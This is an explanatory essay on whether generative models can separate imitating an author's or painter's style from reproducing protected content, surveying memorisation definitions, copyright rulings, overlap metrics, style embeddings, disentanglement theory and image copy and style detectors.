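# Can a model be trained to distinguish imitating a style from reproducing content?

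## What style, content and copying mean, and how overlap is measured

A generative model produces new text or images after training on a large collection of existing ones. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in each text. It learns grammar, facts and the habits of individual writers, and sometimes memorizes whole passages word for word. Image models can likewise learn a painter's palette or memorize a particular photograph.

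A user who asks a language model for a page in the style of a living novelist may get a new scene, with new characters, in prose that a devoted reader would take for the novelist's own. The model may also reproduce a page from one of the novels. Both outputs answer the request, and a user who doesn't know the books well may be unable to tell which one they received. The technical problem is to make the model much more likely to write the new scene than to reproduce the existing page.

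### Style, content and expression

Content is what a work says or shows, including its subject, events, characters and facts. Style is how an author or artist tends to express content, through diction, rhythm, palette or brushwork. Expression is the specific wording or image that conveys the content. If a lighthouse keeper drowns in a novel, the drowning is content, the novelist's habit of ending paragraphs with a short, flat statement is style, and the words that describe the drowning are expression. Expression belongs to one work, but the novelist can use the same style in new books, so it is at least coherent to ask a model for the style alone.

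Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, put the distinction in terms of probability. Each author *a* has a distribution over contents, C_a, which describes what the author tends to write about. Each author also has an expression distribution, S_a(t | c): the probability that the author, with content *c* to convey, writes the text *t*. Wang and colleagues identify style with S_a. Readers and models see neither distribution. They see only finished texts, which follow the mixture

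T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t | c) dC_a(c).

The probability that the author writes exactly the text *t* is the average, over every possible content, of the chance that the author would express that content as *t*, with each content weighted by how often the author chooses it.

The finished texts do not show which of their regularities belong to S_a and which to C_a. Suppose the word "tide" appears on 40 per cent of a novelist's pages. Perhaps 80 per cent of the pages concern the sea, and the word appears on half of those but never on the pages about towns. Or perhaps the novelist uses tidal images whatever the subject, so the word appears on 40 per cent of both sea pages and town pages. Both explanations give the same overall count, but they predict different results for a story set in an inland bank. The word should be absent under the first explanation and appear on 40 per cent of pages under the second.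 More books would help if some were set inland, but the novelist may have written only about the sea.

Sorting the pages into "sea" and "town" also assumes a view of what counts as content, which the formula does not supply. If contents are defined so finely that each admits only one wording, C_a explains everything and nothing is left to style. Everything becomes style if S_a is the same for every content. Both splits are absurd, but both reproduce T_a perfectly. Any method that separates style from content therefore needs outside information, such as texts by one author on many subjects, texts by many authors on one subject, or a plain restatement of each passage that keeps the facts and removes the style.

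Wang and colleagues set three requirements for a model that writes on request: its output should be faithful to the author's style, convey the content the user specified, and not simply copy from the training data. The third requirement is needed because nothing matches a novelist's style better than the novelist's own prose. A score for style fidelity (how reliably readers or software judge an output to be in the target style) therefore favours copying unless another measure penalises it. Ordinary training also fails to separate style from copying. Next-token prediction on a novelist's books rewards the model for giving high probability to the word that actually follows, whether the model has learned a stylistic habit or memorised the passage.

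### Three things "distinguish" can mean

Distinguishing style from content can mean three abilities. The first is recognition, or judging whether two existing works share a style, a subject, a run of wording, or some combination. The second is generation, or writing in a style on request without reproducing passages, even when the prompt is adversarial (chosen to defeat the safeguards). The third concerns storage, and a model has it when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer hold the information needed to recover the passage.

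A system can have one of these without the others. Software that checks every output against a library of books and blocks matches can keep the novelist's page from the user, but the underlying model can still write that page. A model that recognises an author very accurately may still reproduce that author's text.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define terms for what a model stores and what it outputs. A model has *memorised* a piece of training data when an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. *Regurgitation* is the output of such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. *Extraction* is regurgitation that the user intended. Memorisation is therefore a property of the trained model, while regurgitation and extraction happen when someone prompts it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this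 difference to Google Books, which stores scans of complete books but permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one full page in ten from its search results.

Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve the word "memorisation" for near-exact copies, and two of their examples show what that includes and excludes. Researchers at Google DeepMind prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a grainier, slightly shifted version of a photograph in its training set. This is extraction, and therefore proof of memorisation. In the other example, a user asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character was unmistakable, but no such picture existed for the model to copy, so under their definition the output shows generalisation rather than memorisation. They classify imitation of a writer's style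 the same way, though they acknowledge that people sometimes speak of a model memorising "a writer's unique style".

Under this definition, claims about what a model stores are also harder to support than claims about what it outputs. One successful extraction proves that a passage is in the weights, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it is absent, because using a longer prompt or repeating the same prompt many times often extracts text that a single short prompt does not.

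Developers can change a model's behaviour in several ways. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as one author's collected novels. An *adapter* reduces the computation fine-tuning needs by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, the addition to each large weight matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices. *Preference optimisation* trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A pair might consist of a paraphrase and a verbatim passage. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The data to remove are called the forget set, and the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same are called the retain set.

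### Where copyright draws the line

Copyright law is much of the reason developers care about this distinction, and its basic rule is close to the definitions above. It protects expression but not ideas. In the United States, Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any idea, concept or principle, whatever form an author presents it in. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) counts artistic styles such as Cubism among the unprotected ideas, along with the general notion of a detective story. *When Style Becomes Substance* (Yi, 2026) recounts that American courts have commonly rejected claims to an artist's style on this ground.

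The exact boundary between style and protected content is less certain. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025) states that copyright does not protect a creator's style "as a separate element", but a footnote adds that reproducing a "style" may in some cases capture protectable elements of a work. The Office also considers style relevant to fair use, the American defence that excuses some unauthorised copying after a court weighs four factors. One factor is harm to the market for the original, which the Office thinks stylistic imitation can cause even when the output resembles no particular work. So imitating an author's style may count against a developer who trained on the author's books, even though the author does not own the style. According to the law firm Schwabe, the Office's 2024 report on digital replicas recommended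 that any new federal law on them leave out artistic style.

Yi would go further, by analogy with architecture. American law does not protect individual arches or columns, but it does protect an original arrangement of them in a building. On Yi's argument, the law could treat Van Gogh's particular combination of swirling brushstrokes and vivid colour as expression, even though he could not have owned either element alone. The analogy's weakness is that an architect's arrangement exists in one design, while a style recurs across hundreds of canvases that arrange their elements differently.

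Copyright can protect a work's characters and plot as well as its wording. Haviv and colleagues describe this protection as ranging from thin to thick. A news report consists mostly of facts, so its protection is thin and covers only near-identical wording. A novel reflects many free choices, so its protection is thick, and someone who rewrites it in new words may still infringe by keeping its distinctive characters, relationships and narrative structure.

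Judge Sidney Stein applied this kind of reasoning in October 2025, in a class action by authors against OpenAI. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025), he held that a reasonable jury could find a ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel because it reproduced the setting, plot and characters. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) adds that he thought the summary conveyed the book's "overall tone and feel", and that he distinguished the case from an earlier one in which summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. His ruling let the claim proceed but did not find that OpenAI had infringed.

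European Union law uses a different test, whether the work is the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025) summarises a December 2025 judgment about tables and modular furniture. Under that judgment, an object is a work if it reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. Infringement depends on whether creative elements of the work reappear recognisably in the other object, and it is irrelevant whether the two give the same overall visual impression. This seems to leave less room than "tone and feel" for a claim to a general style, though a furniture case is limited evidence of how the law would treat prose.

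In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the scope of EU copyright's pastiche exception, in a case about a two-second sample from the band Kraftwerk. According to the Court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), the exception covers creations that evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and use some of its protected elements to conduct a recognisable artistic dialogue with it. Overt stylistic imitation can be such a dialogue, but concealed imitation and plagiarism cannot. The Court did not say whether a style is protected in the first place. The legal blog IPKat notes in *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) that the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Emiliou, thought styles are not always unprotected ideas, and that someone who closely imitates the style of a *single* work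 may be borrowing elements that are original, especially in combination. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, expects the exception to cover some AI images in a well-known studio's look, but not regurgitated training data, because it involves no artistic dialogue.

Narrative voice is probably the hardest case for prose. Anyone may use the clipped first person of hard-boiled crime fiction, because it belongs to a genre. But the voice of a particular narrator who has a name, grievances and a favourite oath is partly a character, and characters can have thick protection. None of these rulings establishes where a genre's voice becomes a character.

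### Why memorisation and infringement are separate questions

Haviv and colleagues argue persuasively that memorisation is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A model that has memorised an alphabetical list of the fifty American states can reproduce it without infringing, because nobody owns the list. The same is true of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which Cooper and Grimmelmann give as an example of a work in the public domain, and of text reproduced under licence or in circumstances that amount to fair use. Conversely, image generators draw recognisable copyrighted characters from prompts that never name them, in poses and scenes that match no training image. A court might well find that these images infringe, even though a test for near-exact copies would not detect them.

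The two groups of scholars disagree mainly over whether a model's weights are themselves a legal copy of what it has memorised. Haviv and colleagues also doubt what extraction experiments prove, because the experimenter often supplies much of the answer. In one study, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model by prompting it with other passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues would rather test outputs, asking whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether something similar would have arisen without access to the original. Their analysis covers only American law. A method that stops a model from reciting text removes one route to infringement, but its effect on the others has to be measured separately.

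### Counting shared words

Most measurements of copying start with wording, because a computer can count matches. An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. The n-gram overlap between an output and a source is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the source. With a small *n*, the overlap includes ordinary phrases, so a large *n* is needed to detect only sustained copying.

The *longest common subsequence* of two texts is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L, a score from research on automatic summaries, turns its length L into a number between 0 and 1. With *m* words in the source and *k* in the output, recall is L/m, precision is L/k, and the usual balanced combination of the two is 2L/(m + k). BLEU comes from machine translation. It takes the n-gram overlaps p₁ to p₄ for runs of one to four words, counting a repeated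 run only as often as the source contains it, and combines them as

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the source, in which case B = e^(1 − m/k) lowers the score.

The table shows how these measures behave on an invented 15-word source sentence: "The widow Harl kept nine clocks, and not one of them agreed with the tide." It compares the source with a near-copy, a paraphrase, and a pastiche on a new subject, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

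| Output | Words | Shared three-word runs | Trigram overlap | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy: "The widow Harl kept nine clocks, and none of them agreed with the tide." | 14 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 13 | 26/29 = 0.90 |
| Paraphrase: "Harl, whose husband was dead, owned nine timepieces that never matched the sea's rise and fall." | 16 | 0 of 14 | 0.00 | 3 | 6/31 = 0.19 |
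| Pastiche: "The ferryman owned four umbrellas, and not one of them had met the rain." | 14 | 3 of 12 | 0.25 | 7 | 14/29 = 0.48 |

Both scores are high for the near-copy. So is BLEU, at 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the pastiche and 0 for the paraphrase. But the paraphrase scores lowest even though it keeps all the content of the source sentence (the widow, the nine clocks and their quarrel with the sea). The pastiche, which is about a ferryman's umbrellas, scores more than twice as high as the paraphrase on ROUGE-L.

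The pastiche's score comes from five consecutive words, "and not one of them", plus two instances of "the". Any English speaker might use these words, so the score doesn't reflect style. Another imitation could keep the joke without the phrase: "My uncle bought a barometer each spring, and the weather ignored them all." The manner is much the same, a count of household objects followed by nature's indifference to them, but its trigram overlap is 0 and its ROUGE-L is 0.14, below even the paraphrase. Detecting the paraphrase requires scores for reused characters and events in addition to word counts, and measuring style requires a separate method.

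Measures of overlap also depend on how long a match must be to count. Extraction studies typically look for verbatim runs of 50 to 100 tokens or more, and Haviv and colleagues put 100 tokens at about 75 words. By that standard, even the near-copy is too short to count. Matches this long rarely occur by chance. Long thresholds also suit searches of an entire training set, where engineers use compact indexes such as MinHash signatures and Bloom filters because comparing every pair of texts would take too long. But no length threshold follows the legal test. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite an American court that found the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the copyright in the film, and another that refused protection to a longer phrase, "most personal sort of deodorant".

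## Text embeddings trained to recognise an author on any topic

A sentence about a barometer and a sentence about nine clocks can have much the same style but almost no words in common, so a measure of style cannot rely on counting shared words. For prose, the usual tool is a style embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. (Researchers have built comparable descriptors for images.) Engineers train the network to give similar lists to texts in the same style. To compare two lists, they usually treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus this number.

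Training requires many examples of texts that share a style, but nobody has sorted millions of texts by style. Researchers instead use texts with known authors. They assume that two texts by the same person share a style, and train the network to recognise same-author pairs, a task called authorship verification.

The assumption has a serious flaw, because authors also keep to their subjects. If one novelist writes only about the sea and another only about banks, a network can match their books perfectly from mentions of boats and ledgers. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly credits a story to Arthur Conan Doyle because it associates him with detective fiction.

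Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, used posts from the discussion site Reddit to measure how much networks trained to recognise authors rely on topic. Their networks started from RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, and had to pick which of two posts had the same author as a given post. A network trained with randomly chosen wrong answers was right 77 per cent of the time when the wrong answer was again random, but only 59 per cent of the time when it came from the same conversation as the given post. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the network lost most of its apparent skill at recognising authors when topic no longer helped.

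### Training on wrong answers from the same conversation

To address this, Wegmann and colleagues used such hard cases in training. They drew 210,000 posts from 100 Reddit communities as anchors. For each anchor, they picked another post by the same author at random (the positive) and a post by someone else in the anchor's conversation (the negative). People in one conversation tend to discuss the same topic, so a network that matches posts by topic will often wrongly choose the negative.

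The network learns from these triplets through a triplet loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

Here d(a, p) and d(a, n) are the distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative, and m is a margin. Wegmann and colleagues used cosine distance and a margin of 0.5. The loss is zero once the negative is at least 0.5 further from the anchor than the positive. Until then, training moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative further away.

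Suppose the anchor is a terse post about the sea. One embedding records only topic, so two texts are at distance 0 if their topics match and 1 if they differ. A second does the same for style. A third weights topic and style equally, so two texts that match on only one are 0.5 apart. The table gives each embedding's loss on three possible triplets.

| Positive (same author) | Negative (other author) | Topic only | Equal mix | Style only |
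|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, sea | Ornate, bank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terse, sea | Ornate, sea | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Terse, bank | Ornate, sea | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the topic-only embedding puts the positive at distance 1 and the negative at distance 0, so its loss is 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. In the top row, an embedding that ignores style completely already has zero loss. Taking the negative from the same conversation, as in the middle row, penalises that embedding, but the equal mix still has zero loss. The loss penalises an embedding for containing any topic only when the author has also changed the subject. In the training data of Wegmann and colleagues, 27 per cent of the positives came from the anchor's own conversation and 56 per cent from the same Reddit community. Many of their triplets therefore resembled the middle row, which may help to explain why so much content remained after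 training.

The retrained network scored 68 per cent on same-conversation cases and 70 per cent on random ones, so it no longer depended much on easy differences in topic. Wegmann and colleagues point out that some content is still useful even within a conversation, since two posts probably have different authors if one mentions "my husband" and the other "my wife".

### Testing whether style outweighs content

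Accuracy at identifying authors is indirect evidence that a model has learned style, since any remaining clue to identity can raise it. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, had already built a test that holds content fixed by using paraphrases. Each item has two pairs of paraphrased sentences. In one item, the first pair is "Are you one of their fans?" and a version that starts "r u a fan". The second pair describes a young doctor's bad haircut, once formally and once informally. The model has to match the sentences across pairs by formality, and it can't use content to do so because the pairs are about different topics. The test has 815 items on formality, 815 on simplicity, 100 on contractions and 100 on number substitutions such as "4ever".

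A model can pass STEL and still weigh content far more heavily than style, because no STEL question requires choosing between them. Wegmann and colleagues therefore made a harder version, STEL-or-Content. The anchor is now "r u a fan", and the model must choose between the informal haircut sentence, which matches the anchor's style, and "Are you one of their fans?", which matches its content. A model that weighs style more heavily picks the haircut sentence.

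Unmodified RoBERTa scored 0.80 on STEL but only 0.05 on STEL-or-Content, so it detected style but almost always chose matching content over matching style. Training with random negatives raised the STEL-or-Content score to 0.24, negatives from the same community raised it to 0.32, and negatives from the same conversation raised it to 0.42. Despite this large improvement, even the best of these embeddings chose matching content more often than matching style, scoring below the 0.5 expected by chance. The average also combines very different scores for individual features: 0.69 on formality, 0.24 on simplicity, and 0.04 or less on contractions and number substitutions.

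There are reasons not to take 0.42 too literally. The test is very hard because the wrong answer usually shares many words with the anchor. Some answer keys may also be wrong, because the labels show only which sentence in each paraphrase pair is more formal, and a "formal" sentence in one pair can be less formal than an "informal" one in another. A network could also get a high score by choosing the sentence whose content is less similar to the anchor's. Wegmann and colleagues think theirs did not do this, since it also did well on authorship and on the original STEL, though its STEL score had dropped from 0.80 to 0.71.

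For a novelist's style, I would worry more about which features the network learned. When Wegmann and colleagues grouped about 15,000 posts by their embeddings, the clearest patterns were missing final punctuation, a lower-case "i", line breaks, and curly rather than straight apostrophes. These are good clues to who wrote a Reddit post, but copy-editors remove most of them from published novels.

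### StyleDistance: paraphrases made to order

Conversation labels control content only roughly, and most text does not come from conversations. For *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4 write the training examples. They chose 40 style features, including active voice, contractions, long words, metaphor, humour and sarcasm, and for each GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. One sentence in each pair had the feature, and the other had less of it or none. Student annotators agreed with the intended labels 92 per cent of the time.

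In a triplet for active voice, the anchor might be an active sentence about a handbag and the positive an active sentence about tropical disease. In half the triplets, the negative is a passive version of the handbag sentence, and in the other half its content differs from the anchor's. Triplets of the first kind match the bottom row of the table above, which penalises any trace of topic, and Patel and colleagues could produce them deliberately. Their 4,000 pairs yielded about 320,000 triplets. They trained one network on these alone and another on an equal mix of these and the Reddit triplets.

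On a version of STEL-or-Content that adds emoji use, the mixed network averaged 0.29 and the purely synthetic one 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the embedding of Wegmann and colleagues. That embedding's score is lower than the earlier 0.42 because Patel and colleagues weighted every feature equally, whereas the earlier average gave most of the weight to the 1,630 items on formality and simplicity. Again, only formality scored above 0.5.

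For literature, it matters more whether training on 40 features teaches the network anything about others. When Patel and colleagues removed the tested features from the synthetic training data, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.22. It fell to 0.18 when they also removed related features. That still preserved about half of the original gain over unmodified RoBERTa, so some of the learning transfers. But all the training examples are single sentences, so the network can't learn from them that a novelist likes to end paragraphs with a short, flat statement.

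On four sets of authorship verification problems, the mixed network averaged 0.64 and Wegmann and colleagues' embedding averaged 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The mixed network, which controlled for content better, also recognised authors better, but neither embedding identifies authors reliably.

### EAVAE: one encoder for style and another for content

Man and colleagues' system, EAVAE, encodes style and content separately, because a single embedding has to hold both together. They first train a style encoder on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors, using negatives that share many words with the anchor. They then add a content encoder. Each encoder turns a document into a code with some random noise, and a generator is trained to rebuild the document from the two codes. A penalty discourages the codes from carrying unnecessary information.

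The generator also acts as a discriminator. It determines from two style codes whether one author wrote both documents, and from two content codes whether the documents have similar topics. It must also explain each answer, which it learns to do from explanations generated by another language model. The training pairs are deliberately hard, consisting of documents by one author on different topics and documents by different authors on the same topic.

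Man and colleagues tested EAVAE on a collection that ranges from board-game reviews to questions about science. The system ranks possible matches for each document, and the score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right author, so third place counts as a third. EAVAE scored 47.3 per cent and placed the right author in the top eight 72.2 per cent of the time. Wegmann and colleagues' embedding scored 10.1 and 16.0 per cent on the same measures, but it came from a much smaller network with far less training data. EAVAE's own first stage is a fairer comparison, at 41.2 and 52.7 per cent. So is a version with one shared encoder, which scored 44.5 and 58.3 per cent, so separate encoders do seem to improve attribution.

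Whether they separate style from content is less clear. Man and colleagues assume that the two codes are independent, which they write as

q(z_s, z_c | d) = q(z_s | d) q(z_c | d),

where z_s and z_c are the style and content codes for document d. This equation says only that, for a given document, the noise in one code is unrelated to the noise in the other. It would hold for two identical copies of the same encoder. Nor does any term in the training loss directly penalise topic in the style code. The pressure comes from the hard pairs, on which topic is misleading, and from the general penalty on information. Better attribution across topics is consistent with a cleaner style code, but the direct check would be to try to recover the topic from that code, and Man and colleagues' main experiments do not include one.

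### Recovering the topic from a style embedding

Wibisono and Wang (2026) ran this kind of check on the two earlier embeddings in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*. They wanted a representation of style alone so that they could revise texts, such as course descriptions, without changing the subject. They used short reviews like "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless." Half were about food and half about drink, and, independently, half were positive and half negative. They counted the food or drink as content and the adjectives as style, because research in this area conventionally treats sentiment as part of style. They then trained classifiers to recover each label from the embeddings.

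The classifiers distinguished texts about food from texts about drink with 97 per cent accuracy using Patel and colleagues' embedding and 96 per cent using Wegmann and colleagues' embedding. They distinguished positive texts from negative ones with 100 per cent accuracy using either embedding. Random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate on both tasks.

The reviews are very short and artificial, and a classifier can exploit a signal that has little effect on the cosine between two texts. These figures therefore show that the embeddings contain content, but not that content dominates them. The low STEL-or-Content scores are better evidence on whether it does. Even if content doesn't dominate, its presence matters when an engineer uses the embedding to control a generator's style, because the generator may also receive the author's topics.

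Wibisono and Wang also trained their own pair of codes, using texts with the same content and texts with the same style. This separated style from content almost perfectly on the food and drink reviews, where a classifier recovered the item from the style code only 52 per cent of the time. They then tried 20,000 news headlines, using a language model to supply the matched examples, and the style code captured mostly grammatical structure. When they gave a headline about a court ruling on gerrymandering in New York the style of one about cash aid in Togo, the result was "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City", which mentions neither the court nor the ruling.

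### When separation is possible in theory

Could a better network learn the distinction from ordinary text, with no matched examples? Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it cannot without further assumptions about both the model and the data. A simple case shows why. Let style *s* and content *c* each be one number, drawn independently from the standard bell curve, and define

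u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2.

Then *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A model that stores *u* and *v*, and unmixes them whenever it generates a text, produces exactly the same texts as a model that stores *s* and *c*, so no amount of text can reveal which model is right. But in the model that stores *u* and *v*, any change in style alters both stored numbers. Locatello and colleagues proved that equally thorough mixtures exist whenever there are two or more independent factors with a probability density. They also trained over 12,000 models on seven image datasets, and found that the random seed and tuning affected how well a model separated the factors more than the choice of method did. Without labels, they could not tell which models had separated the factors well.

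Paired data changes the situation. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, consider pairs of observations, x = f(c, s) and x′ = f(c, s′), which share one part, *c*, and may differ in the other. They train an encoder *g* to minimise

E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared difference between the codes for the two members of a pair, so minimising it removes anything that varies within pairs. Subtracting the entropy H, which measures how widely the codes spread out, pushes the encoder to keep everything else. At the minimum, *g* contains exactly the shared part, up to a reversible relabelling.

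The proof needs several conditions:

- The function *f* is smooth and reversible, so each observation comes from exactly one combination of the two parts.
- Almost every combination of the two parts has some probability of occurring.
- Every aspect of the varying part has a chance of changing within a pair, and can change freely over some range.
- The code has as many dimensions as the shared part.

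The last of these had visible effects in simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, where an encoder given more dimensions than it needed used the extra ones to encode the part it should have discarded.

The mathematics does not depend on calling the part that paired examples share "content". For a style embedding, the pairs share a style and vary in content, so the encoder should isolate style. The choice of pairs therefore defines what counts as style. If the pairs are texts by the same author, style is whatever stays constant across that author's texts, including the subject matter if a novelist writes only about the sea.

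Style and content can remain related even when a model isolates one from the other. In one simulation, the content influenced the style, as a funeral might call for a formal tone. The learned code captured the content almost perfectly, but it also predicted 80 per cent of the variation in style, compared with 7 per cent when the two were independent. So recovering the topic of natural text from a style code doesn't prove that the encoder failed.

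Wibisono and Wang's separation result uses stronger assumptions and is easier to follow. It assumes that each combination of content and style produces its own unique text embedding, and that content and style are statistically independent. It also assumes that the training data includes examples with the same content in different styles and examples with the same style on different contents. If the content code never changes when only style changes, the style code never changes when only content changes, and the two codes together reconstruct the original embedding exactly, then the content code depends only on content, the style code depends only on style, and neither loses any information. The proof does not establish how close a real network gets when these conditions are nearly but not exactly met.

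### Where novels break the assumptions

For fiction, the least realistic condition is that style and content are independent. A writer of clipped, violent sentences is more likely to write about detectives than about christenings, and probably chose the style and the subject for related reasons. The requirement that nearly every combination of style and content can occur is also hard to meet. Two novelists rarely write the same scene, so no library contains most content in most styles. A language model can supply the missing versions, as it did for Patel and colleagues, but then the training data depend on what the model preserves when it paraphrases.

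A text may also have more than one explanation. A flat sentence about a drowning could come from a writer who is always flat, or from an effusive writer whose narrator is numb with shock. The flatness is the author's style in the first case and a fact about the character in the second. An author's style also varies between books, as it changes over decades and from narrator to narrator, and the author could have phrased almost any sentence in several ways. Wang and colleagues' definition of style as a probability distribution over wordings allows for this variation, but a theorem in which style and content determine the text does not.

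### Whether complete separation is the right aim

These methods may also be pursuing the wrong goal. A novelist might describe a bank failure in images of tides, and readers would recognise the author by those images even though the story has nothing to do with the sea. By most definitions, what a writer notices and compares things to is content. An embedding that removed all of it would keep sentence length and punctuation but lose much of what readers value. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) treats whether style can be separated from content as an open question, and cites earlier work in which supposedly topic-neutral features varied with topic.

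Results on fiction give this view some support. Miralles-González and colleagues had a language model rewrite each text in a neutral style, then measured how well a model could predict the original from the neutral version, given one example of a candidate author's writing. On a 2012 set of fiction problems, this method identified the right author 71 per cent of the time with an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 38 per cent for StyleDistance and 27 per cent for the embedding of Wegmann and colleagues. Model size explains part of the gap, since the method reached only 44 per cent with a one-billion-parameter model.

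Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, tested how well Wegmann and colleagues' embedding and GPT-4o could tell an author's real continuation of a passage from a machine-written one. On fiction, the embedding was right 70 per cent of the time when GPT-4o wrote the machine continuation and 67 per cent when a Llama model did. GPT-4o was right 96 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively. Abbas suggests that meaning and narrative coherence may matter more in fiction. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o had memorised some of the passages, which came from public-domain books on Project Gutenberg.

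I find the objection convincing as a point about literary style, but we still need a boundary between style and content. A model that imitates the sea novelist can put tidal images in a new story without copying anything. It is less free to borrow a detective who appears in all of another novelist's books, because copyright can protect a character. Both the images and the detective recur from book to book, so a network trained with only authors' names as labels has no training signal that distinguishes them.

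## Image generators: measuring a painter's style and removing it

As with novelists, a network that learns styles from artists' names may also learn what each artist tended to paint. But with pictures, unlike prose, simple edits can change the look and leave the subject alone, or do roughly the reverse. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone blurs or recolours it. A painting turned upside down keeps its palette and brushwork, although the subject becomes harder to make out. Researchers have used such edits to train two detectors, one for copies and one for styles.

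### A detector for copies

*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SSCD, a network built to help moderators find new uploads of images they have already reviewed. The paper counts two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source, so two tourists' photographs of the same tower are not copies.

SSCD turns an image into 512 numbers. In each round of training, it receives two edited versions of each of 4,096 images. The edits include crops, flips, colour changes, blurring, and added text or emoji. The network has to match each version to its twin among 8,190 versions of other images. For version *i* with twin *j*, the loss is

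ℓ = −log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity between two versions and τ, set at 0.05, magnifies small differences. If there were only one other image, a similarity of 0.8 to the twin and 0.6 to the other would give a loss of 0.02, while equal similarities would give 0.69. The network reduces this loss by ignoring the edits and keeping whatever identifies the particular picture.

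A second term in the loss pushes each image away from its nearest neighbour with a different source, so that two paintings of the same harbour end up far apart. Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on 50,000 query images, 10,000 of which were true copies. Adding the second term raised average precision, measured with one threshold for all queries, from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100. In a preliminary experiment, it also made the network worse at classifying objects, which suits a copy detector because it should treat pictures of two different dogs as unrelated.

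SSCD sometimes wrongly matches separate photographs of the same landmark, and it can miss a copied picture that fills a small corner of a collage. Engineers still used it to prepare *MONET* (2026), a large collection of images for training generators. It helped them remove 5.22 million near-duplicates that a simpler fingerprint had missed, but it also produced false matches among pictures based on a shared template.

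### A detector for styles

Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) came two years after SSCD and reversed some of its design choices. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork and composition. They collected 511,921 images whose captions contained at least one of 3,840 style tags, mostly names of artists, media and movements. Their training loss is much like SSCD's, but two images count as a match if they share a tag.

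They also trained CSD to match edited versions of the same image, using only flips, rotations and resizing. They left out blurring and colour changes because those edits alter the style, and CSD would have learned to ignore the difference. Before training, they used SSCD to merge near-copies in the collection. Otherwise CSD could have made many of its style matches by recognising the same painting.

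The table shows what each training procedure encourages. These are expectations, not measured scores.

| Compared with the original painting | Copy detector (SSCD) | Style detector (CSD) |
|---|---|---|
| The same painting, flipped | match | match |
| The same painting, blurred and recoloured | match | weaker match |
| A new scene by the same painter | no match | match |
| The same scene by another painter | no match | no match |

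CSD gives a high score to both a flipped copy of a painting and a new scene in the same style, so it cannot tell imitation from reproduction on its own. If CSD matches a generated image to a painter but SSCD matches it to no training picture, the image is probably an imitation.

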